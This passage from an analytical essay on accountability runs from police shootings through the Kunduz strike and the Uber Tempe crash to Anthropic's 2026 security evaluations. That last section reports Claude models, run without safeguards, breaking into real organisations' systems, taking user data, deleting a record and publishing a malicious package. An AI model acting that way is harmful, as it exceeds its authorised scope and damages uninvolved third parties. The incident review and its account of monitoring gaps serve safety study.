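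### The result in later cases

The Supreme Court sent the case back, and in September 2025 the Fifth Circuit ruled for Felix again. Higginbotham, writing for the same three judges, this time reviewed the whole stop and found each step reasonable. The opinion reasoned that if Felix had stayed on the road, Barnes might have injured him or started a chase in rush-hour traffic. By stepping onto the car, Felix could at least hang on and order Barnes to stop. The opinion also said that he "did exactly what he was trained to do".

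Higginbotham had thus reached opposite conclusions about the same shooting within two years. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, criticised the court for deciding without new briefing. Fomby and Fomby argue that the ruling lets police shoot any driver who might flee. This somewhat overstates the ruling, which also relied on the danger to Felix and to other drivers. But the opinion does describe the shooting as a reasonable way to end the risk "of flight", which is a looser justification than the deadly threat in *Plumhoff*. The Supreme Court declined to take the case a second time (*Order List*, 27 April 2026), but such a refusal does not endorse the ruling.

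The wider view did not change the result in a Virginia case either, though there the officer lost under both tests. Charles Byers, who had a serious mental illness, was holding a hatchet at his side and backing away from two officers. One of them shot at him from about 25 feet away while Byers was looking over his shoulder, then shot him in the back as he ran. The trial judge considered only the final moments. In *Margaret Byers v. Gordon Painter*, Keenan (2026) held for the Fourth Circuit that this was the wrong test after *Barnes*, but that the force was also unreasonable on the full facts alleged. One of the three judges dissented.

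In a third case, the Supreme Court told the Eighth Circuit to reconsider a ruling against an officer who had fired a launcher. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), the judges reached the same result and said they had never used the moment-of-threat rule. These three cases show that a court can adopt the longer view and still decide a case much as before, but they are too few to show that the time frame rarely matters.

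Some states have gone further by statute. In 2019, California amended section 835a of its Penal Code to allow deadly force only when an officer reasonably believes, based on the totality of the circumstances, that it is necessary. The statute defines those circumstances to include what the officer and the other person did leading up to the shooting. A court applying it to the Houston case would have to consider Felix's decision to step onto the sill. But the definition mentions only the conduct of the two people in the encounter, not that of the department that sent the officer.

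### Judging the department and its training

A reviewer who wants to look beyond the shots in the Houston case could ask three different questions:

- **The officer's earlier conduct:** Was it reasonable for Felix to step onto the car?
- **The organisation's plan:** Was it sensible to have an officer working alone stop drivers over unpaid tolls, when the authorities could have sent a bill?
- **The organisation's training:** What had Felix learned to do when a driver pulls away?

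*Barnes* deals only with the first. American courts address the other two in claims against the city or county. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a local government is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, not merely because it employs someone who broke the law. A single decision about one operation can be enough if it comes from an official with final authority. In *Pembaur v. City of Cincinnati* (1986), a county prosecutor told deputies to go into a doctor's clinic to find two witnesses, and they chopped down the door with an axe. The county was liable because of the prosecutor's instruction.

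The leading case on training is *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989). Police in Canton, Ohio, arrested Geraldine Harris, who slumped to the floor several times at the station. Nobody called for medical help. City rules left shift commanders to decide when a detainee needed it, but gave them no special training in how to tell. The Supreme Court held that a city can be liable for poor training, but only if the failure amounts to "deliberate indifference" to people's rights and actually causes the violation. For example, the Court said, when a city arms its officers and expects them to arrest fleeing suspects, the need to teach them the legal limits on deadly force is so obvious that failing to do so could count as deliberate indifference.

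A claimant must show more than ordinary carelessness by the city. The Court reasoned that a claimant can almost always name something a city might have done to prevent an incident, so a lower standard would make cities liable for nearly everything their employees did wrong. This standard of fault reflects the same objection about hindsight that the dissenting judges made in *McCann*. In practice it is very hard to satisfy. *Connick v. Thompson* (2011) added that a claimant ordinarily needs to show a pattern of similar violations, and overturned a $14 million award to a man who had spent 14 years on death row after prosecutors withheld evidence.

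The claim against Harris County faced a further obstacle. A claim that a county's policy or training caused a constitutional violation fails if the officer did not commit one. Once Higginbotham had found that Felix acted reasonably, he rejected the claim against the county in two sentences. The remark about training therefore worked in Felix's favour, and no court examined whether the training was adequate. In *McCann*, by contrast, the soldiers' training counted against the state.

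A Houston drug raid in January 2019 shows how much this can leave out. In the Fifth Circuit's *Tuttle v. Gallegos*, Clement (2026) recounts that Officer Gerald Goines invented a heroin purchase to get a warrant to enter a house without knocking. Two supervisors reviewed the warrant and the tactical plan, and one approved the plan. Goines then told the team to expect a man who carried a gun. Within eighty seconds of the entry, police had killed Dennis Tuttle and Rhogena Nicholas, who lived there, and several officers had gunshot wounds.

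In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit granted qualified immunity to Felipe Gallegos, who fired the fatal shots. *Houston officer who fired fatal shots in no-knock warrant case granted qualified immunity* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that one reason was his reasonable belief that the warrant was lawful. That seems fair to Gallegos, who was in much the same position as the soldiers in Gibraltar. Claims remained against Goines, who had supplied the false information, so the case still covered conduct before the shooting. But the city had already won its part of the case before trial, and the appeal concerned only Gallegos.

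### What a longer log would show

Reviewers of AI incidents could make the same substitution without noticing. In the hypothetical backup case, the last command shows only that the agent deleted a folder. The full log would show whether the agent had first looked for a second copy, or had seen the word "backup" and carried on. The log is a better basis for judging the agent, but a reviewer who relies on it alone may miss the company's decisions about permissions and backups. Records of those decisions have to be requested separately, from different people.

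The reviewer should request the agent's instructions and permissions even when the agent seems to have behaved well. A rule like the one that ended the claim against Harris County would end the review as soon as the agent's action looked reasonable given what it had been told, which is when the instructions and permissions most need checking.

As in *Canton*, a critic of the deployment plan should have to identify a specific deficiency and show how it led to the harm. But *Canton*'s deliberate indifference standard exists to limit when cities pay damages. A company deciding whether to change an agent's permissions has no reason to wait for proof that somebody knowingly ignored the risk.

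## The Kunduz hospital strike and the duties of those who plan an attack

The law of armed conflict addresses planners directly, whereas American civil rights law deals with a police department's planning only in a separate claim against the city or county. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out duties for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after a series of failures that began before takeoff.

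### How the crew came to fire on a hospital

The Taliban captured the northern city of Kunduz on 28 September 2015, and Afghan troops and US special forces spent the next few days trying to take it back. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), known in English as Doctors Without Borders, ran a trauma hospital there. US Central Command, which oversaw American operations in Afghanistan, later published a short account of the military's investigation. Its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that MSF had given US officials the hospital's correct coordinates and that the hospital was on the military's "No Strike List" of protected sites.

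General John Campbell, then the commander of US forces in Afghanistan, told reporters that November how the mission began. The crew of an AC-130U, a large aircraft that circles a target and fires from one side, took off more than an hour early because soldiers were reportedly under fire. They left without the normal briefing or the No Strike List. Then the aircraft's electronic link failed, so the crew could not send video to headquarters and could communicate with it only by voice.

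The intended target was an Afghan intelligence service building that the Taliban had taken over. The aircraft's crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved several miles away from their usual orbit. From that distance, the aircraft's sensors placed the target's coordinates in an open field. The crew looked for the nearest large building that matched the description passed on from the Afghan troops, and found the hospital, about 400 metres from the real target.

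The crew soon had a chance to correct the mistake, when the gunship returned to its usual orbit and the same coordinates led to the right building. But after communicating with the American commander on the ground and the soldier directing the aircraft, they turned the weapons back to the hospital. Campbell said the crew had fixated on the physical description. The crew had seen no hostile activity at the hospital, and the ground commander could not see either building.

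About a minute before firing, the crew gave headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. The staff there had the No Strike List but did not notice that the coordinates matched the hospital's.

The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. MSF staff began calling US officials at about 2:19. The officials did not know at first whose weapons were hitting the hospital, and the message passed through several levels of command before the ground commander halted the strike at about 2:38. Roughly 19 of the strike's 30 minutes came after the first warning. CENTCOM called several people's actions during this period inadequate.

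The investigators counted at least 30 deaths. Doctors Without Borders later put the toll at 42, including 14 of its own staff.

A reviewer could reasonably fault the crew, who ignored coordinates that contradicted their belief. But the plan had also removed most of the ways to catch the error. According to a CENTCOM (2016) press release, one reform after the strike was to load the No Strike List into aircraft systems before take-off, "to minimize the reliance on post-launch communications". This is sensible but may not be enough, because headquarters had the list that night and still missed the match. A crew under pressure might miss it too unless the system raises an alarm.

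### Why the military did not call it a war crime

The investigation identified sixteen service members, including a general, whose conduct might call for discipline. Campbell removed one officer from command and sent five people out of Afghanistan. Others received letters of reprimand, formal counselling or retraining, and three aircrew members had to go before boards that would decide whether they could keep their flight certification. Nobody faced a criminal trial. The senior commanders thought administrative penalties were appropriate because the errors were unintentional and equipment failures had contributed to them.

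Campbell concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but not that they had committed a war crime. CENTCOM said that the label is "typically reserved for intentional acts", such as deliberately targeting civilians, and that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. KPBS (2016) reported that MSF had argued the opposite.

Meinie Nicolai, then MSF's president, objected that intent was the wrong threshold. She said the US account amounted to an admission of an uncontrolled operation in a crowded city, and that the penalties were out of proportion to the deaths. She could not understand why nobody had called off the attack when the crew was unsure of the target and had lost its electronic link.

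Part of her argument has legal support. In the *Galić* case in 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a "wilful" attack on civilians includes a reckless one, but not a negligent one. On that reading, even if nobody knew the building was a hospital, an investigator would have to ask whether anyone had recognised a serious risk that it was a civilian building and gone ahead anyway. The crew's uncertainty about the coordinates is evidence that they had doubts, but their apparent confidence in the description suggests negligence rather than recklessness.

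MSF had no way to test this for itself. It asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, an independent body set up under Additional Protocol I, but the commission needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan and never got it. The three generals who led the US inquiry came from outside Afghanistan, and their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses. But the US military was still investigating itself, and much of the evidence remains classified. MSF first saw the report on the day it was made public, after a two-hour oral briefing the day before.

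### The duties in Article 57

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. It then requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one and has no special protection, as a hospital does;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
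- refrain from launching an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Military forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or has special protection. They must warn civilians in advance where circumstances permit. If several targets would give a similar military advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

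The treaty did not formally govern the Kunduz strike because the United States has never ratified it and it covers wars between states, not a government's war against insurgents. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross considers these precautions part of customary law, which binds every state in both kinds of war.

At Kunduz, the first duty and the duty to cancel matter most. The crew and the ground commander could feasibly have resolved the conflict between the coordinates and the description before firing. Many states interpret "feasible" as what was practically possible in the circumstances at the time, which limits the danger of hindsight. This standard is close to the human rights duty to plan with care that the European Court applied in *McCann*.

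States have disagreed about who counts as a planner. When Switzerland ratified the protocol, it limited the planners' duties to officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, a limit it kept until 2005. The United Kingdom holds that the duty to cancel applies only to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. At Kunduz, MSF's calls took so long to have any effect partly because the people who received them could not stop the gunship themselves.

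Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if the superior knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A planner can breach Article 57 even if no subordinate commits a crime, and the breach itself may not be a crime. Because command responsibility ordinarily requires a subordinate's crime, there was no basis for applying it once the US military had decided that the aircrew had committed no war crime.

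Judges applying command responsibility have also had to deal with hindsight. In 2018, the appeals judges of the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander who had been convicted over his troops' crimes in the Central African Republic. By three votes to two, they held that a court must identify what the commander should have done in practice, not just list measures he might have taken in theory.

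### When the weapon selects its target after launch

The US military defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An existing example is a drone that circles an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives at it. The person who launches the drone may not know which radar it will hit, or when.

This leaves that person no later chance to make the judgements in Article 57. They must decide in advance what kinds of object the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and whether any civilian object there could look like a target. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* places human judgement at this stage. On this view, a commander who authorises a weapon to attack certain categories of target within set limits has delegated only the execution and remains responsible for the result.

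The argument depends on the commander being able to predict what the weapon will do. Filler accepts this, and argues that nobody can lawfully use a system unless they can reliably understand how it will behave where they plan to use it. For example, software trained in cities might reliably flag ordinary rural behaviour as hostile. The software would be working as designed, and the fault would lie with whoever sent it to the countryside.

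The Kunduz strike suggests two further conditions. The hospital was on a list that never reached the aircraft, so an autonomous weapon would need current information about protected sites before launch. A telephone call eventually stopped the gunship, although it took 19 minutes. An autonomous weapon would therefore also need a communication link, because without one nobody could cancel the attack after learning of a mistake.

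The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins, and a similar group must approve them again before soldiers use them. Developers must show through realistic testing that the weapon works as expected, stays within its limits of time and area, and either stops or prompts an operator for instructions if it can't.

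Some weapons are exempt, including certain systems that defend a base or ship under an operator's supervision. A weapon needs a new review if its software, mission, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those already approved, so approval covers only a particular use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Such waivers are understandable in a war, but the crew at Kunduz left without a briefing because their mission, too, was urgent.

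The directive was still in force in early 2026, when OpenAI's published contract terms with the Pentagon cited the 2023 version. Congress had added some outside scrutiny in its defence act for 2025, which requires yearly reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither measure replaces Article 57. The officials who approve a weapon cannot verify a target chosen years later, so the commander who launches the weapon must still verify the target.

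As of November 2026, no treaty specifically governed autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

### Does anyone answer when the fault is shared?

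The Kunduz strike is a difficult case for people who want reviews to centre on the plan. The investigators faulted sixteen people for the strike, which killed 42, and none received more than a career penalty. Political theorists call this the "problem of many hands". When many people each contribute a little to a harm, each can blame someone else, and the victims may see nobody held responsible for all of it.

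But a review limited to the final act would probably have held fewer people to account. The gunship's crew honestly believed they were firing on a Taliban position, just as the soldiers in Gibraltar believed they were stopping a bomb. If a reviewer had excused the crew because of that belief and looked no further, no one would have faced consequences for the slow response to MSF's calls or the missing list.

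Filler also denies that shared fault has to leave a gap in accountability. A US Navy captain who is asleep when the ship collides with another through negligence still loses command, because the job includes responsibility for the ship. In Filler's view, any such gap that AI creates results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. The danger is that leaders use a machine's confidence scores and approval steps as a "moral car wash", while junior operators take the blame for decisions they had no practical way to change.

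The captain's rule works well for removing people from a post, but it is harder to defend for criminal punishment because it can apply to someone who did nothing wrong personally. A deployer of AI agents could adopt the milder version, limited to removal, by naming one person before the work starts who must approve the plan and can stop it. That person would answer for the whole deployment even if a later review found faults in several teams.

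Responsibility can also fall on the state. The United States made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families, and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. A state can make such payments without deciding how much each person was at fault. They do little for a family that wants to know who was at fault, especially since the military removed the service members' names from the published report.

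### Proposals to extend command responsibility

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want courts to go much further. They focus on software that recommends targets for people to approve. Their main examples are Gospel, which Israel has used to identify buildings to strike in Gaza, and Lavender, which scores Palestinians from 1 to 100 on their similarity to known militants. According to press reports they cite, Lavender at first flagged as many as 37,000 men as possible militants, with an error rate of up to 10%. Israel's military has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of approved targets.

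If both reported figures are right, up to 3,700 of those men were flagged by mistake. An officer reviewing a single name has little chance of telling whether it is an error, especially under pressure to decide quickly. But the person who adopted the system could have known roughly how many errors to expect before anyone approved a strike, and could have required stronger evidence for each name. That is a good reason to examine the decision to adopt the system as well as the approval of each target.

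Scharf and Bazzy would treat such a system as a "digital subordinate". A commander traditionally has to train subordinates, step in to prevent their crimes and discipline those who commit them. For software, they interpret training as lawful design, rigorous testing and updates to correct errors. They would count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders too, and hold them criminally liable if they should have known that the system would cause unlawful harm. They also propose accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. They prefer these approaches to strict liability, which would punish people regardless of fault.

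The proposal would not have changed the outcome at Kunduz, where people chose the target. But if targeting software had picked out the hospital and a commander had approved the strike after skipping the same checks, that commander could have faced prison under the "should have known" standard for the kind of carelessness that led to letters of reprimand in 2016. It would be odd for a commander's criminal liability to depend on whether a crew or a computer had misidentified the building, even if, as supporters could argue, the 2016 penalties were too light.

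Calling software a "subordinate" raises a further difficulty, because software cannot intend anything in the legal sense, so it is unclear what crime it would have committed for its commander to answer for. Courts also normally require that a superior had effective control over the subordinate. A developer controls the design and testing but usually can't halt a particular strike. A field commander may be able to halt it but can't retrain the model. A procurement officer may be able to do neither once the contract is signed, but could have refused to buy a system without adequate tests. It would be fairer to give each of them a duty that matches what they controlled, as Article 57 does for those who plan or decide upon an attack.

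## The Uber test-car death in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, there to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Unlike at Kunduz, where people chose the target, the machine made part of the mistake in Tempe. Federal investigators listed the driver's inattention first among the causes but addressed all their recommendations to organisations, while prosecutors charged only the driver.

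The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. Because the car recorded its sensor data and filmed its driver, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an almost second-by-second account of it.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car tracked objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

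| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is standing still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane | Still looking down |
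| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Sees a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and starts a one-second delay | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer away, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

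The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object with no history of movement, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber knew that people did this. Its trainee operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly to learn to look out for jaywalkers.

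Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay started. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to soften the impact. The software also limited braking to 0.71 g, about three-quarters of what the police found the car could achieve on that road.

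A rough calculation shows how much these choices may have mattered. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency, and full braking from 43 mph would have stopped it in about 21 metres. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond, the car would still have hit her, but at about 19 mph instead of 39 mph.

Vasquez could have prevented the crash by reacting earlier. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. But Vasquez spent 34% of the car's moving time on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from the streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which operators used to report events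 to Uber's engineers, but the tablet had recorded no interaction at that time.

### How Uber came to rely on one person

The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving, because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic, but a British research centre's test with a real car and a dummy also suggested that the system would have helped.

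Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then introduced a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which it told investigators allowed it to run more test cars. The driver now had to look away from the road now and then to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or object to the driver watching television.

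A camera filmed every driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked a recording of Vasquez before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management. The division also lacked a safety management system, which is a formal arrangement for setting safety policy, assessing risks, checking that protections work and training staff to use them.

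These decisions affect the last term in the formula for expected harm, the chance that safeguards fail. If Vasquez was unavailable as a safeguard about 34% of the time, and Volvo's braking would have failed to prevent a collision in 3 of 20 cases (15%), both would have failed about 5% of the time (0.34 × 0.15). This assumes that the two failures were independent and that the simulated cases were typical, which is doubtful. Still, an unreliable second safeguard can prevent many accidents when the person serving as the first often looks away.

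Uber could have expected drivers to do so, because people who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it closely. Psychologists call this automation complacency. The NTSB cites research finding that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, and Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Complacency also means the terms of the formula can move in opposite directions, since a developer that makes its system fail less often may also make the supervisor less likely to catch the remaining failures.

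The dissenting judges in *McCann* would ask how much of this criticism depends on hindsight. The criticism about monitoring depends on it very little. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. So it knew that some operators used their phones, and the camera in every car could have shown how many.

The decision to switch off Volvo's braking is easier to defend, because running both systems together could have caused new faults. But by December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority. It could have delayed testing at 45 mph until it had done that work, or kept the second operator in the meantime.

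### Different answers on cause, prevention and responsibility

The NTSB found that the "probable cause" of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the software, because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

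The order is hard to justify by cause alone. The crash would probably not have happened if Vasquez had been watching, but Volvo's automatic braking would probably have prevented it too, and better software may have as well. When Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The board did not explain why one of these failures was the probable cause and the others only contributed. One possible reason is that Vasquez was the last person who could have stopped the car, which would make this ranking a judgement by the final act.

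The board made six recommendations: two to the federal road-safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle agencies and one to Uber. None was about disciplining drivers. That makes sense, because Uber already banned phones and dismissed people for using them. A stricter rule would have added little without someone to check whether drivers obeyed it. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car, limited the speed to 25 mph and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

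The board does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so it was left to prosecutors to decide who was responsible. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. The prosecutor there, Polk (2019), wrote a one-page letter that found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She returned the case and recommended that an expert work out what the driver would or should have seen.

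Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor as saying that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame for sending her out without a second employee. The defence also said that the television show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a work phone with a messaging program that Uber employees used. This conflicts with the NTSB's account, but because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide between the two versions.

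The NTSB named the driver first among the causes but directed all its advice on prevention to organisations, and only the driver faced criminal punishment. These outcomes do not contradict each other, because a criminal court needs proof of a crime and the NTSB does not. Uber also faced consequences outside the courts. Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its Tempe operation that May. But the public cannot tell from Polk's letter whether prosecutors thought Uber had behaved acceptably or only that they could not prove a crime.

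### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that people can play a similar role in automated systems. When such a system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

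One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew the sensors could freeze and had started to replace them. Elish points out that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot counts as having failed.

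The Tempe crash fits this pattern in one respect. Uber's software reported no faults on the trip. It delayed braking, sounded its alert and left the driver to handle the emergency, as its designers intended. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

Elish does not claim that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the manufacturer faced lawsuits rather than the technicians. The technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who complained of pain. The overdoses also became public only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

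Vasquez was in a very different position from those technicians. She had a clear view of the road and could take control at any moment by braking or steering. She had completed at least three weeks of training, and Uber had told her not to use a phone. Complacency explains why a supervisor's attention drifts, but playing a television show for the whole trip goes well beyond drifting. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, when it was less certain what Vasquez had been looking at. On the later evidence, Vasquez had a real duty, was able to carry it out, and failed, so blaming her was not a mistake.

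The idea works better as a criticism of how little anyone else was held responsible. If a careful driver with no phone had spent the same five seconds recording an event on the tablet, as Uber required, the car would have given that driver the same alert, 0.2 seconds before impact. Herzberg might still have died, and nobody could have called the driver reckless. A reviewer can test any plan that relies on a human supervisor by imagining a reasonably diligent person in place of the one who failed and asking whether the harm would still have been likely. If so, the plan was at fault whatever the actual supervisor did.

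A company that relies on people to supervise AI agents can also test those people before anything goes wrong, for instance by occasionally inserting a request that they should refuse.

### A driverless car and its remote assistant

The same question arises when the supervisor is not in the car. In January 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. According to the NTSB, the car sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past without a crash while the bus's stop arms were still out.

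School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) put the worker's mistake in its headline, although the investigation was still open. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB's early account covers the worker's answer but also notes that the school district had reported several other incidents, which one wrong answer cannot explain. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already recalled its cars in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the federal road-safety regulator opened a separate inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026.

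## Anthropic's security tests that reached real companies

In 2026, during a series of security tests run by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, four different models got into the computer systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told its agents that they had no internet access, when in fact they did. Waymo's remote worker similarly gave a car wrong information, in that case one wrong answer about a school bus. Anthropic was both developer and deployer. In July it mostly blamed the set-up of the tests, and within six weeks, in September, it blamed the models as well.

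### The four incidents

The tests were capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. Anthropic ran them without the safeguards that normally stop its released models from hacking, because those would have hidden the models' abilities. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model attacks a made-up company's network to find a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, built the test environments. In each run, the model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours with no person taking part.

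Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described three incidents. Anthropic's longer assessment of 9 September added a fourth, from January.

| Model | Harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Got into an outside party's system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | The run used up its computing allowance |
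| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and took user data; in the worst run it also deleted a user record | In the worst run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's live database | The public registry removed the package within an hour; the session timed out while the model was preparing another |
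| An internal research model | Got into one company's system and downloaded files | The model recognised that the company was real and stopped |

Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company during a test. It found three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August because its first search had skipped a set of transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other case as severe.

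### What was wrong with the tests

Anthropic's own accounts identify a long list of planning faults:

- The prompts stated as a fact that there was no internet access.
- A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connections open, and neither company knew.
- None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.
- Some targets became unreachable. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target, and the command for abandoning the task did not work.
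- The fictional company that Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real one.
- For most tests, Anthropic only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, so nobody was in a position to stop a run that went wrong.

Axios added a correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* explaining that the models had not "escaped" from the test environment, which already had an open route out. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing.

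Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admitted that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The chance of safeguards failing, a term in the formula for expected harm, was therefore close to 1 whenever that configuration was wrong. The number of runs was also very large, with 141,006 in Anthropic's first review. Six of them harmed a real organisation, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate is weak evidence about the models, since many of those runs may never have had an open connection or a broken target. The rate among runs that had both could have been far higher.

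Anthropic says it had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within bounds, so the models' exact behaviour was hard to predict. But checking whether a supposedly sealed network is sealed doesn't require predicting a model's behaviour. Anthropic had also described milder reckless behaviour in earlier models, and in April it had begun a company-wide security drive partly because of its growing use of agents. It therefore knew about the hazard, but by its own account it overlooked evaluations in that drive, "and third-party evaluations above all", though they were among the likeliest places to find it.

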